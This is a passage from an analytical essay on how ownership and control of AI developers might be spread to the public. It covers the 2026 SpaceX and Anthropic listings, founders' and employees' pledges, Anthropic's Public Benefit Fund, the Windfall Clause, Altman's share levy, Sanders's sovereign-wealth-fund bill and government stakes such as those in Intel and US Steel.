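Bostrom recognizes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he suspects that a private company or an American state project would give them even less. He also suggests that governments, charities or religious organizations could buy shares for them. But buying just $1,000 of shares for each person in a country of 50 million would cost $50 billion, and a poor country might have better uses for the money.

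Bostrom also suggests that if AI produces almost unlimited wealth, even people who never bought a share might have all they needed. One slightly generous owner with 1,000 galaxies could give everyone alive ten solar systems by giving away 0.1% of them. He doesn't rely on this, because generous people might change their minds and some people care about having more than others. Relying on generosity would also make everyone's future depend on what the owners choose to give.

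### What happened in the 2026 listings

In 2025 a commenter on Bostrom's paper complained that ordinary people could hardly buy shares in AI developers and wanted the law to make these companies go public. SpaceX and Anthropic went public voluntarily the following year. Their listings are a partial test of open investment, because both companies invited individuals to buy at the offer price alongside large investors.

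SpaceX wanted to sell 15% to 20% of its offering to individuals, according to a brokerage executive quoted in NDTV Profit's *Robinhood In 'Food Fight' For Anthropic IPO Retail Allocation*. At five large American brokerages, all eligible customers who asked for shares got some. Anthropic set aside up to 20% for individuals, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). About 15% reportedly went to them, according to Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026).

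These are large parts of small sales, because each company sold only about 4% of its shares. Anthropic's percentage is the money raised divided by the company's value on the first day of trading, so the actual fraction would be somewhat higher if the offer price was below the first-day price.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $75 billion | $79 billion |
| Fraction of the company sold | 4.2% | About 4% |
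| Part of the sale for individuals | 15% to 20% intended | About 15% reported |
| Fraction of the company for individuals | 0.6% to 0.8% | About 0.6% |
| Votes for all buyers together | 0.9% | About 2% to 4% on general matters |

Individuals bought about $12 billion of Anthropic's shares in the offering. An equal split among everyone on Earth would give each person about $1.50 in shares, or $15 if the shares rose tenfold in value.

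Anthropic let people outside the United States buy shares at the offer price. Infobae's *Anthropic permitirá a pequeños inversores de Estados Unidos y otros 14 países* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and nine countries in the European Economic Area, including France, Germany and Spain. These countries and the United States are all rich, and together they have about a tenth of the world's people. The list excludes China, India and every country in Africa and Latin America.

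People elsewhere could buy after trading began if they had a broker that dealt in American shares, but they would pay the market price, which can be higher than the offer price. SpaceX's shares closed 19% above the offer price on their first day, so buyers who had to wait missed a quick gain. Some Americans faced obstacles too. According to Infobae, Fidelity required customers to have at least $25,000 in eligible assets, which would exclude the buyer with $100.

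Companies also have selfish reasons to welcome small investors. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reports that a PitchBook analyst described small investors' money as "less sensitive to price". If small investors will pay more, a company can raise the same amount by selling fewer shares, which leaves more for its existing owners. An open sale may then let more people buy shares, but at a higher price.

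The money from new shares also goes to the company, which can use it to develop AI faster. One commenter on Bostrom's paper therefore suggested that governments buy only from existing shareholders. That would give the company no new cash, but it would pay early stakeholders, which Dai objected to. Anthropic's founders sold only about 1.4% of their shares in the listing, so they kept nearly all of their exposure to the company's later gains and losses.

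The buyers also got very little control. Those who bought Anthropic's shares have about 2% of the votes on general matters if all the company's shares are Class A, or about 4% if half are non-voting Class N shares. Even a government that bought a fifth of the Class A shares, in line with the 20% limit in Bostrom's example, would have only about 10% of those votes.

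## Shares given up voluntarily: pledges, foundations and company funds

A gift of shares, unlike a sale, makes early stakeholders poorer. Anthropic's founders, its employees and the company itself have together promised roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. How much difference these gifts would make depends on who gets the money, who gets the votes and whether the givers can change their minds.

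### The founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together they own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that the pledge is worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

No law obliges Anthropic's founders to keep their pledges. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity, especially if the charity has already spent money relying on it. But the founders haven't named a charity, so nobody has an obvious right to sue. Most of their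 shares are also subject to a lockup of up to a year after the listing, so the pledges won't face a real test until well into 2027.

That leaves only reputation to enforce such pledges, and its record is poor. The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, asks billionaires to promise at least half their wealth and isn't legally binding either. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a review by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that among the original American signatories still alive, only one couple, John and Laura Arnold, had already given away enough to meet the pledge. The others can still meet it through their wills. But the historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

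Some people who have not fulfilled their pledges may have meant to, but their shares gained value faster than they gave them away. Each Anthropic founder has about $20 billion of stock at the offer price. A founder who gave away 5% of it every year, while the shares rose 15% a year, would have about $48 billion after ten years. A pledge to give away 80% therefore needs a deadline, and the Anthropic founders' pledge has none.

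The founders' special vote reportedly doesn't depend on their economic stake, so they probably wouldn't lose control of Anthropic by keeping the pledge. But The Straits Times reported that a founder can lose their place in Founder LLC for selling too many shares. That limit might also cover gifts.

Two early investors in Anthropic, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have gone further. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson whom Pollard cites. American charity law would generally prevent them from taking it back. This partly answers Wei Dai's objection to rewarding early investors, but the couple did not disclose which nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who now decides how to use the money.

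### Employees' pledges

About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee gives to charity, and one for every share from a newer employee. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion at $95 a share.

The match gives employees a strong reason to keep their pledges only if they care about the causes, because an employee who backs out keeps the shares and loses nothing personally. Many employees can't give away most of their stock until spring 2027.

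Much of it may then go into donor-advised funds. The organization that runs such a fund legally owns the donation, so the donor can't reclaim it but can recommend where the money goes. The law sets no yearly minimum for grants, so a donation can take decades to reach a working charity.

Pledging also gives employees influence, because their special votes depend on it. This may favour people who care about the company's mission, but it also gives the most weight to those who had a lot of stock to pledge, often the earliest employees.

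### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has set up the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), committed 5% of its shares to it, subject to shareholders' approval. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay specific groups of people directly, and Anthropic gives AI's harm to workers as an example of a problem that may need bolder measures. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. According to the prospectus, the fund received 846.8 million shares, 5% of the fully diluted total in June.

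At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, or $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes. Five percent of $1.5 trillion is $75 billion. That is about $220 for each resident of the United States or $9 for each person alive, and they would get it once. If the fund kept its capital and spent 4% a year, it could pay each American a little under $9 a year. (The fund's actual shares were worth slightly less, about $70 billion, because the fully diluted total has grown since June.)

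If the same $75 billion went only to ten million workers who had lost their jobs, each would get $7,500. That would help them through a few months but would not replace a career's earnings.

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, which is the offer price according to TechCrunch. The first addition could come at $124.50 a share. If each step is 50% above the last one, a tenfold rise in value would allow five additions and take the fund to 15% of the company. If each step is 50% of the original baseline, the same rise would allow eighteen additions and take the fund to 41%. If the company were worth $15 trillion, those stakes would be worth about $6,600 or $18,000 per American. The first reading is much more plausible, but under either one the board can decide to add nothing.

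The fund's legal form matters more than its size. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic says it preferred this to a charity because it allows more kinds of giving, which is true, since a charity might struggle to justify payments to people who aren't in need. But a charity must use its assets for charitable purposes, and a state attorney general can sue it if it doesn't. A wholly owned company answers to its owner, so Anthropic hasn't yet fully given up the shares it set aside. Anthropic has promised to publish details of the fund's governance, and it could still bind itself with an independent board or a contract. Unless it binds itself, a future board could presumably redirect the money.

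All shareholders pay for this fund, because their fraction of the company falls when the fund hands out its shares. A founder's personal gift, by contrast, costs only the founder. The founders own about 10% of the company, so they would bear about $7 billion of a $70 billion gift.

The fund holds Class N shares, which carry no votes until the fund sells them and they become Class A shares, according to thezvi. This prevents management from using the fund to gain votes, but it also leaves the fund's intended beneficiaries with no say in the company. Elon Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public" instead, The Straits Times reported. Each American would get about two and a half shares. Even if all of those shares carried votes, Americans would gain only about 5% of the votes on general matters, because the founders' special share always has 50.1%.

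The table values all four promises at the offer price. The employees' figures are based on TechCrunch's estimate and on the number of shares Anthropic has reserved for matching. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* puts that number at more than 550 million.

| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | Votes | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | About 1.34 billion | $112 billion | Founders, until they give the shares away | Reputation |
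| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | None until sold | The fund has the shares, but Anthropic owns the fund |
| Company match | About 550 million | $46 billion | None until sold | Anthropic's obligations under its donation plan |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | Employees, until they give the shares away | Reputation and the match |

The founders' pledges make up 45% of the total, and they are also the easiest to withdraw.

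### Foundations that own companies

A foundation can be a company's permanent owner without making anyone rich. The OpenAI Foundation, which holds about a quarter of OpenAI and appoints its board, valued its stake at about $130 billion in October 2025. It then committed $25 billion, about a fifth of that, to health research and to protecting society from risks that AI creates, but set no deadline. It had also started a $50 million fund for community nonprofits and similar groups.

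A foundation's shares don't fund research until the company pays dividends or the foundation sells some. The OpenAI Foundation could sell most of its shares and still choose the company's board. It is more firmly committed to charity than Anthropic's fund, since it is a nonprofit and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can act if it misuses its assets. Both attorneys general negotiated conditions before letting OpenAI's 2025 reorganization go ahead. They can protect the foundation's purpose but can't make it take an active role as an owner.

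Denmark has far more experience with this kind of ownership. Foundations control several of its largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. A Danish founder who gives shares to such a foundation can't take them back, and the foundation needs official approval to change its basic purpose. Many of these foundations also rely on shares that carry extra votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares and about 77% of its votes.

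Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that foundation-owned listed companies in Denmark did at least as well as others, though economists might expect them to do badly because no owner has a personal fortune at stake. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. The foundations may not be the cause, because founders are more likely to endow a foundation with a company that is already stable and profitable, and the famous examples leave out companies that failed early.

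Foundations that control companies can also act forcefully. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground in the obesity drug market, its foundation demanded such large changes that the chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the foundation got its way. It had most of the votes and wanted to improve the business, so employees and investors had less reason to resist than they would if a foundation stopped a profitable AI model.

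Danish foundations seem to be good at keeping a company stable for generations. That stability is reassuring in an ordinary company such as a brewery, but people who fear lasting power may find it alarming in an AI developer, because a foundation can last indefinitely and its board may choose its own successors. American law also discourages foundation ownership. Since 1969, tax rules have generally stopped a private foundation and its main donors from together holding more than 20% of a company's votes.

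### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI developers make a binding commitment in advance to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous compared with the world economy. In its illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the slice between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

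Suppose that world output is $120 trillion a year, roughly its present level, and that there are 8.2 billion people.

| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Donation | Per person alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | 0.1% | $0 | $0 |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | $1.30 |
| $6 trillion | 5% | $971 billion | $118 |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.17 trillion | $265 |

The clause would give the public almost nothing from a company that was merely very successful. It insures against the extreme case in which one developer takes over a large part of the economy.

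O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise costs least before anyone knows who will win. Suppose a company thinks it has a 1% chance of earning $6 trillion in a year two decades from now. Its expected donation is $9.7 billion, which at a discount rate of 10% a year costs about $1.4 billion today. In return, the company might get goodwill from governments and an advantage in recruiting. Once it has won, the same promise costs $971 billion. Signing early also makes the promise easier to defend in court, because American law lets directors give company money away if they can reasonably expect the company to benefit.

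But a promise that costs a company little at first can become very expensive to keep. A company earning 5% of world output could afford to fight any lawsuit for decades, or to pressure the government whose courts would hear it. It might also avoid paying without breaking the contract, by moving profits to a subsidiary that never signed or by spending all its revenue on computers so that it reports no profit. A promise of shares avoids the problem of unreported profit, because shares gain value when investors expect future profits, whatever the company earns this year. Anthropic's fund has this advantage, though later additions to it are not binding in the way the Windfall Clause was meant to be.

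OpenAI tried something similar in 2019, when it capped its first outside investors' returns at a hundred times their investment. Any profits above investors' caps were to go to the nonprofit. The hundredfold cap seemed generous when OpenAI was small, but by 2025 it made it harder to raise money. In that year's reorganization, the nonprofit exchanged its claim on everything above the caps for its present stake and warrant. The company renegotiated its promise before the windfall arrived, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on early promises. Still, the nonprofit had a legal claim that officials could defend, and without one it might have received much less.

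*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models how such a clause would affect a race to build AI. In the model, competing companies are tempted to release AI before it is safe, and a windfall clause reduces that temptation by making winning less valuable. Companies do better by joining in a wide range of cases, especially when the race is more dangerous. However, they must believe that their rivals will pay, so the enforcement problem affects safety as well as the eventual donation.

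A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, points out that letting the winning chief executive choose where the donations go could instead make the race more intense. A rich person has little use for another $100 billion of personal spending but may badly want to direct $100 billion to a favourite cause.

### Giving up wealth but keeping influence

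Many critics of large-scale philanthropy object that donors keep power over the money they give away. An Anthropic founder who gives $16 billion to a foundation and keeps $4 billion can still buy almost anything, and can use the $16 billion to shape science, charity and public debate. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that large foundations exercise public power without answering to voters or customers, and that taxpayers subsidize them. An American who sells shares that cost almost nothing generally owes federal tax of up to 23.8% of the gain. Donating the shares avoids that tax, so the donor allocates money that elected politicians would otherwise have spent.

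Some donors keep much of their influence over what they give away. Fortune reported in November 2026 that most of the Musk Foundation's giving in 2025 went to another Musk nonprofit. In 2022, Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave away their clothing company, and with it a $3 billion fortune, but kept a leading role in the company. An environmental nonprofit got 98% of the shares, which carry no votes, and a trust that the family guides got the other 2%, which carry all the votes.

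Anthropic's gifts also create a conflict of interest. TechCrunch's interviews, as relayed by UA.News, suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to organizations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some of those organizations advise governments on regulating AI companies. Their income would then depend on Anthropic's share price, which can change quickly. By Canelakes' calculation, the estimated value of the employees' pledges, the match and the fund fell from $156 billion to about $144 billion between the first and third days of trading. A safety researcher whose salary depends on that money has a reason to be lenient with the company, even if no donor asks for it.

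Defenders reply that without the gift, the founder would usually keep the money and so have both the fortune and the influence. This is a good reason to welcome a gift, though it doesn't show that a gift is better than a tax. Reich himself partly defends foundations, because they can finance long experiments that companies and governments avoid, and because many donors with different views support a wider range of causes than one government would. His second reason applies better to the thousands of Anthropic employees who have made pledges than to seven founders who have worked together for years. Donors can also help people who have no vote where the money is, such as the poor in other countries.

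Donors can even let others choose the cause. GiveDirectly, a nonprofit that Pollard describes, sends cash without conditions to poor households, who decide what to buy. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 randomly selected residents decide how to give away €25 million, most of her inheritance. Anthropic's founders could do either with their $112 billion. They could also let a randomly selected group decide how to vote the shares before anyone sells them, which would spread some control along with the money. Their pledges don't commit them to that.

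## Shares redistributed by law: levies, government stakes and forced dilution

A tax is compulsory, unlike the pledges of Anthropic's founders, which they can withdraw. A legislature could move shares from early stakeholders to the public through a levy that companies pay in new shares every year, or by ordering one large issue of shares to a public wealth fund, which holds assets on behalf of a population. A government could also take a stake in return for money or a permit, give shares directly to citizens, or leave ownership alone and abolish founders' extra votes. Most current proposals would make founders poorer, but only some would weaken their control.

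### Why compel anyone?

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, describes AI as a public resource in its opening findings. Developers trained their models, mostly without permission or payment, on books, songs, computer code and conversations produced by hundreds of millions of people. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two law professors whose idea Sanders used, argue that the models would be worthless without this material and that the public is therefore entitled to some of the profits.

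They are right that the material was essential, but so were the chips, the electricity and the engineers. If every essential contributor could claim the whole value, the claims would add up to several times what the companies are worth. The argument supports some payment, perhaps a large one, but it doesn't determine whether the public should get 5% or 50%.

Sanders also argues that AI threatens the jobs, privacy and mental health of people who own no part of the companies, and he wants the public to be able to slow it down, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. This is a reason to give the public votes, because a dividend does nothing to prevent a dangerous decision. But governments can also restrain companies through regulation, so supporters of public ownership need to explain what votes would add.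 Their best answer is probably that a director hears about a company's plans before it acts, while a regulator often hears about them afterwards.

Another argument for compulsion is that a law can bind every large developer at once, whereas a company that gives away shares voluntarily dilutes its own shareholders while its rivals' shareholders keep their full stakes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that companies and officials negotiate voluntary deals in private, and that this administration or the next could undo them. A later Congress could also repeal a tax, but it would have to do so in public.

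### Sam Altman's yearly levy

In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed a share levy, a tax that companies pay in their own newly issued shares. Companies above a certain valuation would give 2.5% of their value each year to an American Equity Fund, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment from the fund, partly in cash and partly in shares.

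A company with 975 million shares would issue 25 million new ones to the fund, which would then own 2.5% of the 1 billion total. The company would spend no cash. Calculating the bill doesn't require valuing the company, because 2.5% of the shares is 2.5% of the company at any price. Altman also argues that companies can disguise their profits or move them abroad, while a share gives its owner a claim on the whole company.

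Everyone who owned shares before the levy keeps 97.5% of the company after one year and 97.5% of that after the next. After *n* years they keep

0.975^*n*.

A stake that shrinks by 2.5% a year falls to 78% of its original size after ten years and to half after about 27 years (ln 0.5 / ln 0.975). A founder who starts with 42% would have 33% after ten years and 21% after 27.

The founder could still become much richer. If the company's value grew 15% a year, the founder's holding would triple in ten years instead of quadrupling. The levy would also do little to stop the runaway fortune described earlier. If it fell only on that fortune's owners, they would reach half of world wealth in 60 years rather than 49. Altman wouldn't regard this as a failure, because he wanted "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one" and thought the levy had to stay well below companies' average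 growth rate.

Altman estimated the payments at about $13,500 per adult. He assumed that American companies, then worth about $50 trillion, and private land, worth about $30 trillion, would both double in value in a decade and that the taxes would lower their value by 15%. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

The 15% looks too low for a permanent levy. Investors who expect to lose 2.5% of their holding every year will pay less for it today. Suppose a company pays out a fraction *y* of its value each year and the payouts grow steadily. The levy lowers the price of its existing shares to about

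*y* / (*y* + 0.025)

of what it was. If *y* is 4%, the price falls by 38%, and a fall of only 15% would require payouts of about 14% a year. With a 38% fall in the value of both companies and land, each adult would get about $9,800. The missing value hasn't disappeared, because it is the market's estimate of what the public will receive later. But the people who invest in new companies would notice the difference.

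### How a levy can leave control unchanged

Altman didn't say whether the new shares would carry votes. The table applies his levy to SpaceX and Anthropic, assuming nothing else about their shares changes. The last column also assumes that Anthropic pays in ordinary or non-voting shares.

| Years of levy | Existing holders' economic stake | Musk's votes if new shares carry none | Musk's votes if new shares carry one each | Musk's votes if SpaceX issues every class in proportion | Anthropic founders' special vote |
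|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 78% | 82.4% | 78% | 64% | 50.1% |
| 27 | 50% | 82.4% | 69% | 42% | 50.1% |
| 50 | 28% | 82.4% | 54% | 23% | 50.1% |

If SpaceX paid in non-voting shares, the public could eventually own nearly all of the company and still have no votes. If it paid in one-vote shares, Musk would lose his voting majority after about 57 years, at age 112, but his Class B shares would still elect five of the eight directors. He would lose the majority after 20 years if SpaceX had to hand over ten-vote shares as well as one-vote shares.

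At Anthropic, no levy can dilute the founders' special vote, so the law would have to change that share as well.

### Half of every AI company at once

Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would address voting rights directly by requiring a company that owes the tax to issue new shares of every class until the Treasury held half of each, regardless of the company's charter. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100. Giving a fund a fraction *q* of a company takes *q*/(1 − *q*) new shares for each existing one, so a 5% stake takes about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing shares.

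The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, large models or advanced robotics. These include chip makers such as Nvidia as well as model developers. Companies with other businesses would have to separate out their AI business, and the fund would own half of that business only.

If SpaceX's separated AI company kept its parent's share structure, Musk's voting power there would fall from 82.4% to 41.2%. The law would give the government's fund half of the company and exactly half the votes, including half the Class B votes. The fund would usually have most of the control, because it could block any resolution and, under plurality voting, fill every board seat unless all the other shareholders united against it.

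Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share to the fund. Sanders introduced the bill four months before Anthropic published its share structure, and the text doesn't settle how two holders would divide a vote fixed at 50.1% or the right to choose most of the directors.

A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and name its directors. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve five years and publish their votes, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare this to the Federal Reserve. But four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, giving it a majority. In 2025 the Supreme Court also let President Trump remove members of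 several agencies who had similar protection from removal, while their lawsuits continued.

The tax, which Sanders calls "one-time", would apply again whenever a company later issued shares, including shares for employees, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, half of it already owned by the fund, raises $10 billion by selling new shares to investors. It must give the fund an equal number of new shares. After the sale, the investors own $10 billion of shares, the fund has gained $5 billion, and the other private shareholders have lost $5 billion. The bill would therefore work like a permanent 50% tax on raising money by selling shares, and companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead.

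Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. The payment would be yearly, although the title of Reason's article, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), describes it as monthly.

Fast-growing AI companies pay small dividends or none, so most of that cash would have to come from elsewhere. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest borrowing against the shares or regularly selling some, and think this wouldn't reduce the fund's influence. But if the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to 30% in ten years. It could avoid this by electing directors who pay larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

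Reason also objects that the bill would reduce the value of the companies it depends on. The fund's directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this hurt shareholders. Reason argues that this contradicts the aim of making the public rich. The aims do conflict, but a voter might reasonably accept a smaller dividend for safer AI. If the companies lost 30% of their value, the yearly payment would be about $720.

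Republicans controlled both houses of Congress when Sanders introduced the bill, so it had little chance of passing. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a House proposal, whose sponsors include Representative Greg Casar, that would tax large AI companies without changing who owns them. The tax would fall on revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Its rate would rise automatically with unemployment, and the money would create jobs. This would help workers sooner than a stake that pays no dividends, but it would give the public no votes in the companies.

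### The talks on a 5% stake in OpenAI

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, including people without investments. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the American government 5% of the company. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth $42.6 billion, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026).

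The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* reports that Altman wants every leading American developer to contribute a 5% stake to a shared fund modelled on Alaska's. Alaska invests oil revenue and paid residents a dividend of $1,000 in 2025. OpenAI's stake alone would be worth $125 per American, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each person about $6. If every company covered by Sanders's estimate contributed 5%, the yearly payment would be about $100.

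The talks had been going on for more than a year by then but were still at an early stage, and the plan would probably need an act of Congress. Trump had confirmed the talks in June, saying that the public "essentially becomes a partner", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put the shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund, according to a Semafor report relayed by MEXC. Neither OpenAI nor the government has announced an agreement.

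Neither has announced whether the shares would carry votes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect non-voting shares or a right to part of the revenue. Votes would hardly matter at OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint all the directors.

### What the government can do with Intel and US Steel

The Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Two of them show that the size of a stake is a poor guide to control.

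In August 2025 the US government got about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it money Intel had expected to receive as grants. Days earlier, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, so Tan negotiated under pressure. The government's shares carry votes, but Intel announced that the government would take no board seat and would vote as Intel's board recommended, with limited exceptions. The stake therefore strengthens the current directors against other shareholders.

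The US government holds a single "golden share" in US Steel, which it demanded in 2025 as a condition for letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the business. The share carries no claim on profits, but it lets the government choose one director and veto certain decisions, such as closing plants, moving jobs abroad or moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh. Trump exercises these rights while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments will do so afterwards. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration threatened to use its veto.

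A golden share in an AI developer could give the government a veto over releasing a dangerous model without costing shareholders any of their profits. But one politician would hold that veto and would have to follow fewer procedures than a regulator does.

The best-known alternative is Norway's oil fund. Managers at the central bank run it at arm's length from the finance ministry, vote at nearly all the companies it holds shares in and publish their votes before the meetings. The fund may not hold more than 10% of any company's votes. In 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but the other shareholders approved it. Norway's method makes it unlikely that the government will abuse its votes, but it would not restrain a founder who has most of the votes.

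| Arrangement | Size of stake | Votes | Who casts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's levy | 2.5% more each year | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes in every class | Seven commissioners |
| OpenAI talks | 5% | Not settled | Not settled |
| Intel | About 10% | Ordinary votes | The government, usually following Intel's board |
| US Steel | One share with no claim on profits | Veto over certain decisions | The president, later two departments |
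| Norway's fund | At most 10% of a company's votes | Ordinary votes | Managers at the central bank |

### Shares for citizens, or only fewer votes for founders

A government could also give shares directly to individuals instead of putting them in a fund. The United States already has a way to do this, since the Treasury puts $1,000 into a Trump Account for each citizen born between 2025 and 2028. One of Anthropic's founders plans to donate to the programme, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids*. By law the accounts hold funds that track broad indexes of American companies, so fund managers, rather than the children or their parents, vote the shares.

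If citizens received AI shares directly, they could vote them, and no president could dismiss them for how they voted. But someone with $125 of OpenAI stock has little reason to study the company's safety record. Many would also sell their shares. Altman wanted to forbid people to sell or borrow against their future payments from his fund, because otherwise some would soon have nothing. His rule wouldn't stop them from selling shares they had already received.

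Removing super-voting rights would have the opposite effect, since founders would keep their wealth but lose votes. With one vote per share, Zuckerberg's voting power at Meta would fall from 61% to 13%, and Page and Brin would have a little over a tenth of Alphabet's votes. Anthropic's founders would have about 22% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still choose most of the directors.

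Musk would still have 40% of SpaceX's votes, even without his conditional shares. By the turnout formula given earlier, that is a majority of the votes cast whenever fewer than two thirds of the other votes are cast. Equal votes would let SpaceX's other shareholders reliably outvote him only if his stake were also smaller.

In 1988 the SEC tried a milder measure, a rule to stop listed companies from reducing the voting rights of their existing shareholders. An appeals court struck it down two years later because Congress had not given the SEC power over how companies distribute votes. A similar federal rule would therefore need new legislation from Congress.

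### When does a tax become a seizure?

The US Constitution's guarantee of just compensation, which Bostrom relies on to protect foreign shareholders, doesn't apply to taxes. A share levy's legality could therefore depend on whether courts accept it as a tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, and argue that shares, too, are an ordinary article of commerce.

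A later case is harder for them. A federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay for it. The Court distinguished raisins from Maryland's oysters because wild oysters belonged to the state until harvested, while growers had produced the raisins themselves. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute makes a similar distinction. He points out that Norway and Alaska filled their funds with revenue from resources that their governments already owned or controlled.

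Sanders's claim that AI is a public resource might therefore matter in court as well as in politics. But Congress can't make a company's shares public property just by saying that the company's models learned from public knowledge.

The levy's defenders can reply that a company issuing new shares gives up no asset, and its shareholders keep every share they had. But a judge might care more that, under Sanders's bill, those shareholders would lose half their claim on profits and half their votes. Congress could reduce the legal risk by setting the tax in dollars and allowing companies to pay in shares. Maryland's law also provided for payment in money. But a founder who wanted to keep control would then pay in cash, so the law would redistribute fewer votes.

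The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would make a tax on owning shares almost unworkable. Income taxes are exempt, and taxes on an activity need only be uniform across the country. This is probably why Sanders's bill calls its levy an excise on "systemically important AI activity", even though the amount depends entirely on the company's shares. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Congress may tax wealth itself.

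A levy of 2.5% seems much more likely to survive a court challenge than one of 50%. Courts rarely reject a tax just because it is high, but taking half of a company and seats on its board looks a lot like a purchase without payment. Altman suggested a constitutional amendment to fix the range of allowable rates. That would settle most of these doubts, but three quarters of the states would have to ratify it.

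### Leaving Delaware, or leaving America

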